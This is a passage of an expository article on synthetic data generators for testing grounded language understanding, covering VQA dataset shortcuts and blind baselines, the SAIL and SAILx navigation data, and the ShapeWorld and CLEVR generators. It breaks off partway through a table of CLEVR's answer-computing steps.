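# Synthetic data generators for testing how multimodal systems understand language

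## Language grounding and the idea of generated test data

Language grounding connects words to the objects, properties, places and actions they refer to in a perceived world. A system that can pick out the red cup among several cups has grounded "red" and "cup", at least for those cups. Researchers test grounding by giving a system some language and something to perceive, usually a picture or a simulated environment, and checking whether it relates the two correctly. Most of the test material comes from people, who take the photographs and write the sentences. It can also come from synthetic data generators, which are programs that create a small world, write sentences about it, and compute the right answer or action for each one.

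*Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (2021) contrasts two meanings of the word "grounding". In natural language processing, it means linking a concept to some context, such as a knowledge base, an image or a stretch of discourse. In cognitive science, it means how people build up shared knowledge in order to communicate. Generated tests mostly cover the link between a sentence and a world, and leave out the conversation in which a listener could ask what the speaker meant.

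That link matters because words alone may not supply it. In *Virtual Embodiment*, Kiela, Bulat and colleagues (2016) ask whether anyone could learn Chinese from nothing but a very sophisticated Chinese dictionary. A program that learns the meanings of words only from the words around them is in much the same position.

There are two kinds of grounding tests. In the first, the system receives a picture and must either judge whether a sentence about it is true or answer a question about it. Visual question answering (VQA) is the best-known task of this kind. In the second, the system controls an agent in an environment and must carry out instructions such as "go to the end of the hall and turn left". The SAIL dataset, for example, pairs navigation instructions with actions in a maze-like environment.

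### How people build and score a fixed dataset

A fixed dataset is a set of examples that researchers collect once, usually with the help of paid annotators, and reuse unchanged to compare systems. The VQA dataset is typical. To build it, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) took 204,721 photographs from an existing collection and had online workers write three questions about each. They asked the workers to stump an imaginary smart robot, which could recognise objects, scenes and facial expressions, with questions that any human could answer from the picture. Ten other workers then answered each question in a word or a brief phrase.

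A system's answer scores min(*n*/3, 1), where *n* is the number of those ten people who gave exactly that answer. If five people call a wall white, four call it tan and one calls it off-white, then "white" and "tan" both get full marks and "off-white" gets a third. Developers train their systems on one part of the data and test them on another. The organisers scored answers on their own server and never published results for one portion of the test questions, so that they could spot systems tuned too closely to the public leaderboard.

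The scoring rule gives full marks for either answer to a yes/no question when six people say "yes" and four say "no". According to *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey of the field, always answering "yes" scores 71% on yes/no questions, although "yes" is the majority answer to only 58% of them. The collected text and images are also biased. Kuhnle and Copestake (2017), in *Deep learning evaluation using deep linguistic processing*, point out that the pay on crowdsourcing platforms rewards speed, and therefore simple sentences, and that photographs reflect what people choose to photograph. In the VQA dataset, the animals are mostly cats and dogs, and the sports are mostly baseball and tennis.

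### Answering without looking

A blind baseline is a model that receives the language but no picture. Its score shows how much of a test a system can pass by guessing without the picture. On the VQA dataset, Agrawal and colleagues measured 48.76% for one such model. Adding the picture to the same design raised the score by about five points, to 53.74%, while people who saw the picture reached 83.30%.

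*Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, 2016) tested whether a standard model changed its answer to a question when the picture changed, using 263 questions that each occurred with at least 25 pictures. For 56% of the questions, the model gave the same answer on at least half of the pictures. Two newer models, which weight some regions of the picture more than others, did this for 42% and 40% of the questions. When questions were cut short, the standard model had already reached its final answer after half the words for 40% of them. It also failed on a picture of green safety cones, because its training data included green things and cones but no green cones.

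The models behaved this way because, as the same study notes, training pushes a model to capture the statistics of its dataset, and in this dataset guesses were often right. The question "What covers the ground?" occurred only with pictures of snow, because the workers were looking at the picture when they wrote it, and few people would ask that about bare ground. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports more such regularities. "Tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that begin "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a", without reading the rest, scores 87%. A regularity that lets a model answer correctly without the ability under test is called a shortcut.

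Goyal and colleagues then tried to repair the dataset. They showed workers 24 photographs similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the same question has a different answer. A blind model gives the same answer for both pictures, so it must get at least one wrong. When trained on the original data, the best existing model scored 60.36% on the original data and 54.22% on the balanced data, while the blind baseline fell from 48.21% to 41.40%. After training on the balanced data, which was about twice as large, the best model recovered to 59.14% and the blind baseline only to 43.01%. The gap between them was now 16 points, up from 12 on the original data, so the new training had restored some reliance on the picture.

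For 22% of the questions, however, the workers could find no suitable picture among the 24. For a question like "What color is the banana?", it is hard to find a photograph where the answer isn't "yellow", but very easy to draw such a picture.

### From scene record to sentence and answer

A generator lets the experimenter control the task (which ability to test and how the system must respond), the language (which words and sentence patterns occur), and the world (which objects appear, how many, and where). For example, to generate a test item with the sentence "the red square is left of the blue circle", the program first samples objects at random and stores them in an internal list, the scene record, from which it derives the picture, the sentence and the answer. In this invented example, the program records positions as fractions of the picture's width and height, measured from the top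 left corner.

| Object | Shape | Colour | Across | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | square | red | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 2 | circle | blue | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 3 | square | blue | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 4 | circle | red | 0.10 | 0.75 |

The program draws one shape per row, then fills the slots in a sentence template, "the [colour] [shape] is left of the [colour] [shape]". Before it accepts the phrase "the red square", it searches the record for matches and finds only object 1. If there were two red squares, the phrase would be ambiguous and the program would have to choose other words. To check whether the sentence is true, the program compares the horizontal positions of the two objects. Object 1 is at 0.25 and object 2 is at 0.70, so the sentence is true, and no annotator has to look at the picture.

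The program adds objects 3 and 4 as distractors, so that a model needs the whole description to identify the target. If the scene had only one square, a model could ignore the word "red". In this scene, a model that looks for any square may choose object 3, which is to the right of the blue circle, and wrongly answer "false". A model that ignores "blue" may mistake object 4 for the blue circle and make the same error. But a model that ignored shapes and checked only whether red things are to the left of blue things would still answer correctly, so the program has to sample many scenes and vary the arrangement.

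To make a false example, the program can swap the two phrases to get "the blue circle is left of the red square". This is a hard negative, a false sentence that differs from a true one in a single controlled respect. Both sentences contain the same words, so a model has to use their order. Alternatively, the program can keep the sentence and exchange the positions of objects 1 and 2 in the record. This produces the kind of pair that took Goyal and colleagues thousands of hours of human annotation to collect, and it works for objects of any colour. The same record can also be used for instruction-following tasks. If an agent is in the middle of the scene and the instruction is "go to the red square", the program can compute from the coordinates that the agent must move left and slightly up.

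The answer is exact, but only relative to a chosen definition. On a flat picture, "left of" can mean a smaller horizontal coordinate. In a scene with depth, the choice is less obvious. People's use of such words depends on viewpoint and context. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016), in *CLEVR*, found this difficult to match and settled for a simple rule based on the direction of the camera.

### Small worlds before 2017

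Programs that handle language about small artificial worlds go back to SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970. A person typed sentences about coloured blocks in a simulated box, and the program used hand-written rules to move the blocks or answer questions about them. Johnson and colleagues count SHRDLU among the first demonstrations of how brittle such rules are. Test-data generators reverse the roles, with the program supplying the language. DAQUAR, a question-answering dataset from 2014, contained 420 questions generated from eight templates alongside its human-written ones. The bAbI tasks, which Weston, Bordes and colleagues introduced in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015), went much further, though with text alone. Their program simulates a few characters who walk between rooms and pick things up, turns commands such as "joe get football" into varied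 English, and reads the answer to "Where is the football?" off the state of the simulation. Each of the twenty tasks tests one skill, and one of them, like SHRDLU, involves questions about the positions of blocks. *Neural Module Networks* (2015) added images with SHAPES, which has 244 yes/no questions about arrangements of coloured shapes, each paired with 64 different images. CLEVR followed at the end of 2016 with rendered three-dimensional scenes. Kuhnle and Copestake then presented ShapeWorld in *SHAPEWORLD* (2017), and Can and Yuret presented SAILx, which generates navigation instructions, in *A new dataset and model for learning to understand navigational instructions* (2018). New generators still appear, such as the one in *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025), which is devoted to words for position.

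Kiela and colleagues made the general case for simulated worlds in 2016. They argued that human meaning rests on bodily experience, so a machine should learn what "bumping into a wall" means by bumping into walls. A physical robot could not do this often enough, because the learning methods of the time needed millions of samples for narrow tasks. They thought a robot would take much longer than a human lifetime to acquire extensive language. A simulated agent is far less limited, and its designers can start with a simple world and add complexity as the agent improves, without supervising every step.

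This proposal includes no experiment, and it concerns how machines should learn rather than how to test them. By its standard, a still picture with a sentence is a poor substitute for experience because it has neither time nor interaction. Following instructions comes closer. The practical advantages still apply to testing, whether or not one accepts the theory of meaning behind them. Kuhnle and Copestake, for instance, take from it the idea that a simulation can isolate a problem from its noisy real-world surroundings.

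### Benchmarks for an application, simulators for an ability

*Evaluating visually grounded language capabilities using microworlds*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis (Kuhnle, 2020), makes the fullest argument for using generators as test instruments. Kuhnle traces the trouble with VQA to the use of one dataset for two purposes. One is to compare systems for an application. In speech recognition, for example, nobody can write down the rules that turn sound into words, so a large sample of real recordings is the best available description of the task, and a higher score on it is a fair sign of a more useful system. The other purpose is to find out whether a system has a certain ability, such as counting. The rules of counting can be stated, and people expect a system that can count to handle cases unlike those in its training. Kuhnle observes that to test this, most people would collect or make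 pictures with different numbers of things in them and adjust the difficulty as they went, rather than download photographs in bulk, pay people to write questions about them, and keep the questions that begin "How many".

Kuhnle proposes testing abilities with configurable simulators and unit tests, a method from software engineering that checks one function in isolation. A system should score either near 100% or well below it, and a gain of half a point over a rival system means little.

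The results for SHAPES illustrate why the two purposes need different data. *Neural Module Networks* describes a model that builds a network from small parts to match the grammar of each question. It scored 90.6% on SHAPES, against 65.3% for an earlier type of model. On the VQA dataset, which uses photographs, the full version led by only about one point, 54.8% to 53.7%, so the difference between the two designs was much clearer on the generated questions. The SHAPES answers were unbalanced, and always giving the more common of the two scored 63.0%. The earlier model did barely better than that, which means it had learned very little about the shapes.

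Kuhnle wants simulators to complement benchmarks, and the same results show why. If judged by SHAPES alone, the new model would have looked like a far bigger advance in answering questions about photographs than it was. In Kuhnle's example, a system's ability to count abstract shapes does not show how well it estimates the size of a crowd. Johnson and colleagues add that a hand-written program with CLEVR's small universe built in might do well on CLEVR but would not work in real settings.

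*Neural Module Networks* and Kuhnle and Copestake both call success on such data necessary but not sufficient for real understanding. But failure is evidence against an ability only if the system had a fair chance to learn what the test's pictures and words look like. A system that has seen only photographs, for example, might count people well and still miscount flat cyan pentagons.

Many researchers train a model on generated data and then test it on fresh examples from the same generator, often with altered settings. The model can see as many examples of the format as it needs, so a failure suggests a problem with its design or training. To keep outside knowledge from helping, Weston and colleagues also released the bAbI tasks in Hindi and in English with the words shuffled, and expected a good learning method to do about equally well on all the versions. Training "from scratch" often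 lets in more outside knowledge than this. The models that Johnson and colleagues tested on CLEVR were trained on its generated questions, but they took their image features from a network already trained on photographs.

Other researchers use generated pictures to find out what a vision-language model has learned from natural data, without training it further. Such a model accepts images and text together, and its developers have usually pretrained it on very large collections. Without further training, a wrong answer about a drawn scene is harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to tell left from right or the drawing may be too unlike the pictures it learned from. An easier question about the same scene, such as whether it contains a red square, helps to distinguish these explanations.

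## From human-written directions to a generator: SAIL and SAILx

SAILx is a generator that imitates SAIL, a fixed dataset of human-written directions through mazes, and uses the same furniture, floor patterns and wall pictures. Can and Yuret wrote it after sorting SAIL's sentences by the kind of understanding each requires and finding the dataset too small and too easy to solve by guessing. Few generators have such a close human counterpart, so comparing SAILx with SAIL is a good way to see how much of people's language a template program can reproduce.

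### Directions from six people

MacMahon, Stankiewicz and Kuipers (2006), in *Walk the Talk*, collected the SAIL directions to test MARCO, a program that follows written route instructions using hand-written rules. They built three virtual mazes, each with forty locations along a network of corridors. The long corridors had distinctive floors, such as grass or brick. Each part of a maze had its own wall picture (a butterfly, a fish or the Eiffel Tower), and furniture such as a chair or a hatrack stood at some of the junctions. Six people explored each maze in first-person view until they could find their way efficiently between seven named positions. They then typed directions from one position to another from memory, without seeing a map.

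Another 36 people tried to follow the directions. Nothing in the maze marked the destination, so they had to decide when they had arrived. They ended in the right place on 69% of trials, ranging from 33% for the directions that followers rated worst to 85% for those they rated best. MARCO succeeded on 61%. People's directions leave out many steps that a human reader fills in without much thought, such as turning to face a corridor before walking down it. When MacMahon and colleagues switched off MARCO's rules for inferring these unstated actions, its success rate fell to 28%.

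The directions also vary widely. *Learning to Interpret Natural Language Navigation Instructions from Observations* (Chen and Mooney, 2011) prints five sets of directions for the same route. One consists of three fragments and begins with the misspelled "foward to the fish". Another takes seven sentences and mentions a hatrack along the way as a check. The dataset keeps all the typing errors, as well as cases where a writer confused left with right or called a chair a sofa.

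MacMahon and colleagues had collected the directions only for testing, and Chen and Mooney turned them into training data. The average text had five sentences and called for about ten actions, so Chen and Mooney split the texts into single sentences and paired each with the stretch of path that most followers took at that point. They dropped nearly 300 sentences that matched no action, most of which only said that the reader had reached a numbered position. This left 3,237 sentences by Can and Yuret's count (Chen and Mooney give 3,236), from 706 texts.

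Researchers usually train a system on two of the mazes and test it on the third. On a single sentence, the agent must end in the right place facing the right way, while on a whole text only the place matters. Human followers completed 69.64% of the whole texts, but Chen and Mooney give no human figure for single sentences, so a system that gets 70% of single sentences right has not shown human-level performance. Whole texts are harder because a mistake in any one sentence can take the agent off the route, and the best result on them among the learned systems that Can and Yuret compare is 35.44%. MARCO, whose developers tuned its rules by hand on the same data, scored 77.87% on single sentences and 55.69% on whole texts in Chen and Mooney's tests, better than every learned system in Can and Yuret's comparison.

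### What a blind model gets right

Can and Yuret divided the sentences into eight types. In the largest type, which makes up 31.7% of the dataset, the words alone determine the actions. *Understanding Task-Oriented Language with Deep Learning* (Can, 2018) describes these sentences as mostly plain turns ("turn left") and moves ("go straight two blocks"). The other types require the agent to perceive something in the maze.

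They then trained three models on SAIL. Each reads the sentence and produces one action at a time, choosing from move forward, turn left, turn right and stop. The blind model receives no information about the maze. The bag-of-features model receives a list of what lies in each direction, without distances or order, the usual way to represent the maze at the time. Their own grid model receives a small table with a row for each direction and a cell for each position along it. The table can show, for example, that a sofa is two junctions away and a hatrack is behind it. The scores below are percentages of sentences followed correctly, and each comes from three trained copies of a model acting together.

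| Type of sentence | Example | Share of SAIL | Blind | Bag of features | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | "turn right" | 31.7 | 86.7 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| Turn to X | "turn to the chair" | 7.0 | 85.0 | 87.7 | 88.1 |
| Move to X | "move to the sofa" | 13.4 | 62.8 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| Turn and move to X | "turn and move to the chair" | 1.7 | 44.6 | 64.3 | 73.2 |
| Orient | "turn so that the wall is on your back" | 5.2 | 92.2 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
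| Description | "you should be at the intersection of blue and brown" | 9.6 | 86.5 | 86.2 | 89.4 |
| Move until | "walk forward until you reach the blue floors" | 8.7 | 38.3 | 47.9 | 46.5 |
| Combination | "at the black road intersection take a left" | 22.7 | 20.2 | 33.2 | 35.6 |
| All sentences | | 100 | 63.6 | 69.5 | 71.6 |

Overall, the blind model scored 63.61% and the grid model 71.58%, so removing the maze lowered accuracy by only eight points. The language-only sentences partly explain this, but on the other seven types, weighted by their share of the dataset, the blind model still gets about 53% right, compared with 63% for the grid model.

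Can and Yuret suggest two reasons. First, some sentences that mention an object also state the correct action, as in "turn right to the chair". Second, the actions are repetitive. More than half of the sentences require only a single movement and a stop, or just a stop. Most "orient" sentences require one right turn, and the blind model does as well on them as the grid model. Most descriptions only confirm where the agent already is, so a model that stops is usually right.

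The same weakness affects models that do receive the maze. Can and Yuret often saw models take correct actions for the wrong reasons, though they give no count of such cases. Their example is the instruction "move to the chair". In one version, the model always takes two steps because that was correct in the only training example. In another, it moves once and stops because the chair was always one step away in training. In both versions the model has linked the sentence to a fixed series of actions without learning anything about chairs, yet it scores full marks whenever the chair in a test maze happens to be at the same distance as in training.

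Ünal, Can and Yemez (2019) found a similar gap with images in *Visually Grounded Language Learning For Robot Navigation*. They rebuilt the three mazes in a 3D simulator and trained a model on rendered images. It scored 65.45%, compared with 60.50% for a version without images.

### How finely SAIL can separate two models

Can and Yuret also argue that the test portion of SAIL is too small to distinguish models of similar accuracy. They do not give a calculation, but if a model's true accuracy is *p* and the test contains *n* independent sentences, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a third of SAIL, which is 1,079 sentences, and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/1,079), or 1.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is then about ±2.7 points (1.96 standard errors each way).

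According to Can, the three mazes have 874, 1,293 and 1,070 sentences, which gives intervals between ±2.5 and ±3.0 points. Most researchers test on each maze in turn and average the results, so every sentence serves once as a test item. That narrows the interval to ±1.6 points, which is still wider than many of the gaps between published scores. In the table of results that Ünal and colleagues compiled, the three best scores are 71.05%, 71.64% and 72.82%.

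The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula treats the sentences as independent. They come from only six writers and 126 pairs of start and goal. A model that misinterprets one writer's habits will therefore fail on many sentences. Two models tested on the same sentences can be compared more precisely by counting the sentences on which only one of them succeeds, but this requires per-sentence results, and the published tables contain only totals.

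Training choices can matter more than model design. Ten trained copies of the grid model acting together scored 72.82%, while a single copy averaged 68.53%. Most earlier researchers had tuned their models on the test maze. One earlier model in Can and Yuret's comparison scored 71.05% when tuned this way and 69.98% when its developers set aside part of the training mazes for tuning.

The numbers are even smaller for individual sentence types. "Turn and move to X" has 56 examples, so the grid model's nine-point lead over the bag-of-features model amounts to five sentences. On "move until", the bag-of-features model leads the grid model by four sentences.

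Measuring an accuracy near 70% to within half a point would take about 32,000 test sentences, ten times as many as SAIL contains. Some researchers enlarged the dataset by rule instead of collecting more. *Navigational Instruction Generation as Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Neural Machine Translation* (2016), a study of the reverse task of writing directions, turned each human example into several by swapping values, which produced about 750,000 training examples. For example, "turn left" paired with a left turn also became "turn right" paired with a right turn. The new examples still relied on the wordings people happened to use and described the same three mazes. Can and Yuret generated the mazes as well.

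### How SAILx makes an example

The program begins with an empty 8-by-8 grid and carves a maze with the recursive backtracking algorithm. It starts at a random cell, opens a passage to a random unvisited neighbour, and repeats from there. When a cell has no unvisited neighbours, the program goes back along its path to the last cell that has one. It stops once it has visited all 64 cells. In its standard form, this algorithm leaves exactly one route between any two cells.

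Next, the program places furniture at a random subset of the junctions. It divides the maze into two or three areas with different wall pictures and gives each corridor a single floor pattern. By default it uses the same six pieces of furniture, three pictures and eight floors as SAIL, but the user can change these and the size of the maze.

The program then picks a start and a goal at random, at least four steps apart, and finds the shortest path between them with A*, a standard search algorithm that extends the most promising partial routes first. Human directors' routes were less direct, with an average efficiency of 55% by MacMahon and colleagues' measure.

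The user chooses which sentence types the program should produce. If the path does not suit the requested type, the program rejects it and tries again. Otherwise, it splits the path into turning and moving parts and uses one or two of them for each sentence. It matches the chosen part to a task pattern, a physical situation such as reaching the end of a corridor, and fills in a text template for that pattern.

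Suppose the user asks for "move to X" sentences, and the path runs three steps east to the end of a corridor, then turns right and continues for two steps. The first part is a move that ends at a wall, so it fits the pattern for reaching an end. One template for this pattern combines "move", "go" or "walk" with "to the" and then "end" or "wall", which makes six possible sentences. The program might write "go to the wall". It gets the right answer, three moves and a stop, from the path. In another maze the same sentence might need one move or five, so a model that has memorised "one move and a stop" will fail most of the time. This removes the problem with "move to the chair".

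Can estimates that the language has roughly five task patterns for each sentence type and eight templates for each pattern. *SAILx*, the code that Can and Yuret released, lets users set the number of examples and ensure that no combination of sentence and path occurs twice. Six of its 17 task settings control two-part sentences by specifying which part needs perception. One of these produces a move that depends on what the agent perceives, followed by a turn that depends only on the words. SAILx lets researchers test these kinds of sentences separately, while SAIL mixes them all in its "combination" type, where all three models did worst.

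### How much of the human language SAILx covers

Can and Yuret wrote the templates after studying the SAIL sentences, then measured coverage, the share of human sentences that the program can produce. They also measured it separately for sentences that occur more than once in SAIL. The last column of the table shows how many points each type adds to the overall coverage, calculated by multiplying the type's coverage by its share of the dataset.

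| Type of sentence | Coverage (%) | Coverage of repeated sentences (%) | Points added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | 90.3 | 98.1 | 28.61 |
| Orient | 64.7 | 94.5 | 3.34 |
| Turn and move to X | 50.0 | 70.0 | 0.87 |
| Turn to X | 41.4 | 73.8 | 2.90 |
| Move to X | 33.7 | 61.0 | 4.51 |
| Description | 14.4 | 70.8 | 1.39 |
| Combination | 5.3 | 23.9 | 1.20 |
| Move until | 2.8 | 42.9 | 0.25 |

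Can and Yuret do not give an overall figure, but the last column adds up to 43.1%, which is the share of SAIL sentences that SAILx can produce. Language-only sentences account for 28.6 points of that total. The remaining types, which need perception, make up 68.3% of the dataset and contribute 14.5 points, so SAILx can produce only about 21% of them. It can produce about eight of the 282 "move until" sentences.

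Coverage is much higher for repeated sentences, and Can and Yuret stress that SAILx can generate most of these. But few sentences of the harder types are repeated. The program covers 42.9% of the repeated "move until" sentences and only 2.8% of all "move until" sentences, so at most about 7% of them can be repeats. By the same reasoning, at most 22% of the combinations are repeats. People rarely describe a complicated movement in the same words twice, so templates that match their most common phrases will miss most of what they write.

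The low coverage figures probably count a human sentence only if SAILx can produce it word for word. A sentence with an extra "then" would not count, although a model trained on SAILx might follow it easily. Misspelt sentences would not count either, because SAILx makes no spelling mistakes. But the figures could also be too high, because Can and Yuret measured coverage on the same sentences they had studied to write the templates. Coverage of new directions by other writers would probably be lower.

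### Results on the fixed SAILx set

Can and Yuret also released a fixed set of 105,000 generated examples so that researchers could compare models on identical data. They chose this size so that a model could reach 90% accuracy on most of the sentence types, and they split the set into 70% for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing. They trained ten copies of each model, and the average test accuracy of a single copy was 55.03% for the blind model, 84.61% for the bag-of-features model and 91.82% for the grid model.

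The test portion has about 15,750 examples, which gives the grid model's score an interval of roughly ±0.4 points. The grid model leads the blind model by 37 points, compared with eight on SAIL, and the bag-of-features model by seven points, compared with two on SAIL. The generated data separates the three designs much more clearly because it has more test sentences and more of its answers depend on the maze.

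A score of 55% without any view of the maze is still high. Can and Yuret note that it exceeds the share of language-only sentences in the set. They suspect that the blind model has picked up regularities in the order of the actions, because it receives each previous action as input. The generator varies the length of each movement, but it does not make every series of actions equally likely.

The grid model's seven-point lead over the bag-of-features model is good evidence that the model uses the distance and order of objects, which the grid records. But the generator places objects at varying distances, so many of its sentences depend on this information. The lead therefore does not show that distance and order matter as much in directions written by people, where adding the grid gained two points.

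Can and Yuret preferred to use a generator to compare models by the number of examples each one needs to reach 90% accuracy. They considered accuracy on a fixed set less useful because sufficiently powerful models may all solve the set, even if it is large.

### A test that nobody seems to have run

The 2018 paper reports SAIL results from models trained on SAIL and SAILx results from models trained on SAILx. It does not report the obvious next experiment, which is to train a model on SAILx and test it on the human sentences in SAIL.

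Based on the coverage figures, a model that followed every SAILx sentence perfectly and failed on every sentence outside the program's coverage would get about 43% of SAIL right, 20 points below the blind model trained on SAIL itself. A real model would do better on uncovered sentences that resemble the templates but worse on covered sentences whose writer had mixed up left and right, and only the experiment could show the net effect.

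Ünal, Can and colleagues did not fill the gap in their later work, because they used the human SAIL sentences for both training and testing. They credit the 2018 work with showing that a model learns more efficiently from artificially enlarged data, but that work compared learning speed using only generated sentences.

The closest later work is *Learning from Implicit Information in Natural Language Instructions for Robotic Manipulations* (Can, Zuidberg Dos Martires and colleagues, 2019). For a robot arm that picks up kitchen objects, the team wrote a new generator instead of adapting SAILx. The generator places a target and two distractors in a random grid world, with up to ten objects in all. The language part of the system learned from this data alone, and the team then used it with a real arm and camera on instructions such as "pick up the apple to the right of the black mug". They describe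 this as a demonstration of feasibility. It does not measure performance on varied human directions like those in SAIL.

SAILx seems to have attracted few users. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists the last change to its code in November 2018 and records two stars and no copies by other developers. The abstract of Can's doctoral thesis, reproduced in *Ozan Arkan Can, Ph.D. 2021* (2021), covers the navigation model and the robot arm but does not mention the generator. Others have since asked the same question in different settings. *From Templates to Natural Language* (Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2025) reports that language models trained on synthetic spatial instructions still have difficulty with human-written ones.

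## Pictures and sentences with a known truth value: ShapeWorld and CLEVR

Models in ShapeWorld and CLEVR respond with a single word, whereas an agent in SAILx responds with a series of moves. In ShapeWorld, a model receives a picture and a caption and decides whether the caption is true. In CLEVR, it receives a picture and a question and gives an answer such as "yes", "brown" or "3". Both programs keep the scene record behind every picture and the logical form behind every sentence, so researchers can score each kind of sentence separately and find the kinds a model has not learned.

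### How ShapeWorld makes a picture and a caption

Each object in a ShapeWorld scene record has one of eight shapes, one of seven colours and a position, along with details such as its rotation and exact shade. The program draws the record as a 64 by 64 pixel picture.

SAILx and CLEVR fill templates with words, while ShapeWorld builds the meaning of a caption as a graph, with a node for each noun, adjective or relation and labelled links between them. In the graph for "there is a blue circle", the node for "blue" points to the node for "circle". The program passes the graph to the English Resource Grammar, a large set of hand-written rules that covers about 80% of the sentences in Wikipedia, and the grammar turns it into English. The grammar handles details such as agreement, producing "a square is" but "most squares are". Kuhnle points out that template programs have trouble even with the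 choice between "a" and "an". To add a new shape, the experimenter supplies one new piece of graph, which every existing kind of caption can then use. The method also produces sentences that few annotators would write, such as Kuhnle and Copestake's example "More than one of the seven cyan shapes is a cyan square".

Each part of the graph corresponds to an operation on the scene record. "Square" selects the squares from the list, "green" narrows the selection to green objects, and "most" compares the sizes of two selections. Together, these operations form a logical formula for the whole caption. For "Most squares are green and there are some circles which are blue", Kuhnle and Copestake give a formula equivalent to this one:

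#{*s* : *s* is a square and *s* is green} / #{*s* : *s* is a square} > 1/2, and ∃ *t* : *t* is a circle and *t* is blue

Here # means the number of objects in a set, and ∃ means "there is at least one". Suppose a scene has three green squares, two red squares and one blue circle. The fraction is 3/5, so the first clause is true. The blue circle makes the second clause true, so the whole caption is true. If the program recolours one green square red, the fraction drops to 2/5 and the caption becomes false. The caption is also false if three of six squares are green, because exactly half is not more than half. Under the formula, a single blue circle is enough for "some circles", though many English speakers would expect at least two.

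To make a false example, the program samples a new scene or alters the caption, for example by changing "green" to "red". It then evaluates the formula again and rejects the pair if the caption happens to be true, since a new random scene might also have mostly green squares.

In Kuhnle's later version, the false captions are usually hard negatives. The program chooses which detail to change before it processes the scene. It also chooses numbers and relations in advance, because otherwise the captions would contain patterns, with small numbers tending to go with precise descriptions ("one red square") and large numbers with vague ones ("four shapes").

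The later version has a third truth value, "ambiguous", for borderline cases. An object counts as "to the left of" another only if it is clearly further left and the horizontal distance between them is greater than the vertical distance. "Bigger" applies only to two objects of the same shape, because people find it hard to compare the sizes of different shapes, such as a cross and an ellipse. The program discards every ambiguous picture-sentence pair, which makes the answers more reliable but leaves the tests without cases where people might disagree.

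### What the first ShapeWorld models learned

Kuhnle and Copestake tested several visual question answering models of the time on four datasets. They trained each model from scratch on 640,000 generated examples, and the networks were small by today's standards. The scores therefore do not describe current vision-language models.

The table covers four of the models, including a blind baseline. The multiplication model converts the picture and the caption into two lists of numbers and multiplies them entry by entry. The two co-attention models match words and phrases with regions of the picture, either in both directions at once ("parallel") or in turn ("alternating"). Each cell gives the accuracy first on examples with the training settings, then on test examples, which include shape-colour combinations or numbers of objects that never occurred in training. Random guessing would score about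 50%.

| Dataset | Example caption | Blind | Multiplication | Co-attention, parallel | Co-attention, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shape | "There is a blue rectangle" | 51 / 50 | 81 / 66 | 90 / 78 | 92 / 77 |
| Several shapes | "There is a magenta semicircle" | 62 / 67 | 72 / 72 | 72 / 69 | 71 / 68 |
| Spatial relations | "A white circle is above a pentagon" | 52 / 50 | 57 / 54 | 63 / 64 | 54 / 55 |
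| Quantifiers | "Most shapes are rectangles" | 57 / 56 | 56 / 58 | 76 / 78 | 74 / 78 |

Every model scored between 50% and 65% on spatial relations, although the pictures themselves were not too difficult. When Kuhnle and Copestake trained the same kind of image network only to name an object's shape and colour, it got about 98% right.

The generator can also produce test sets with just one kind of example, which reveal problems that overall scores hide. On single shapes, the blind model scored 100% on true captions but between 0% and 7% on false ones, because it answered "true" almost every time. If a model answers "true" to a fixed share of captions regardless of the picture, its accuracy on true captions and its accuracy on false captions add up to 100%. Only a sum well above 100% shows that the model can tell true captions from false ones.

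The spatial dataset has five such test sets. Some of its true captions use only general descriptions, such as "a shape is below a cross". Its false captions have either a reversed direction or a changed object.

| Spatial test set | Blind | Multiplication | Co-attention, parallel | Co-attention, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, specific descriptions | 69 | 41 | 86 | 100 |
| True, general descriptions | 97 | 4 | 65 | 52 |
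| False, direction reversed | 16 | 98 | 30 | 47 |
| False, first object changed | 17 | 89 | 70 | 56 |
| False, second object changed | 16 | 91 | 68 | 60 |

The multiplication model scored 98% on reversed directions but only 4% on true captions with general descriptions. These scores add up to 102%, about what a constant answer of "false" would produce, so the 98% is not good evidence that the model understood "left" and "right". The parallel co-attention model had the best overall score. Its scores on specific true captions and changed objects add up to about 155%, so it often detected when a caption named an object that was not there. For reversed directions, the sum is only 116%, and the model accepted 70% of these false captions. Most of its advantage over chance therefore came from checking whether the objects existed, and little came from checking where they were.

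Kuhnle and Copestake also tested the co-attention models on sets in which every caption used the same quantifier, such as "most" or "all". The models scored between 50% and 63% on these sets, compared with 78% on the mixed test set. The generator draws each set separately, so these scores need not average to the mixed score. Kuhnle and Copestake suspected that the models had learned a rough estimate of number or majority instead of the quantifiers' exact meanings.

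### How CLEVR makes a question

CLEVR contains 100,000 pictures and nearly a million questions, of which about 853,000 are unique. For each picture, the program samples three to ten objects and renders them with the 3D graphics software Blender, varying the camera and lights slightly. The objects come in three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours, which makes 96 kinds. The program keeps objects a minimum distance apart in the picture so that it is usually clear which one is further left.

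Johnson and colleagues organise the questions into 90 families. Each family has one template for a small program that computes the answer and about four templates for the wording. One wording is "How many [colour] [material] things are there?" If the generator fills the colour slot with "red" and leaves the material slot empty, it produces "How many red things are there?" and a program that takes all the objects, keeps the red ones and counts them. Johnson and colleagues wrote one or two wordings for each family by hand and paid online workers to rephrase them.

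Their paper works through the question "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" for a scene with a small brown cube at the front, a grey cylinder behind it and a large brown cube at the back. The program starts with the innermost phrase of the question and works outwards.

| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take all objects in the scene | small cube, cylinder, large cube |
| 2 | Keep the cylinders | cylinder |
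| 3 | Check that exactly one object is left | cylinder |
| 4 | Find everything behind it | large cube |
| 5 | Keep the cubes | large cube |
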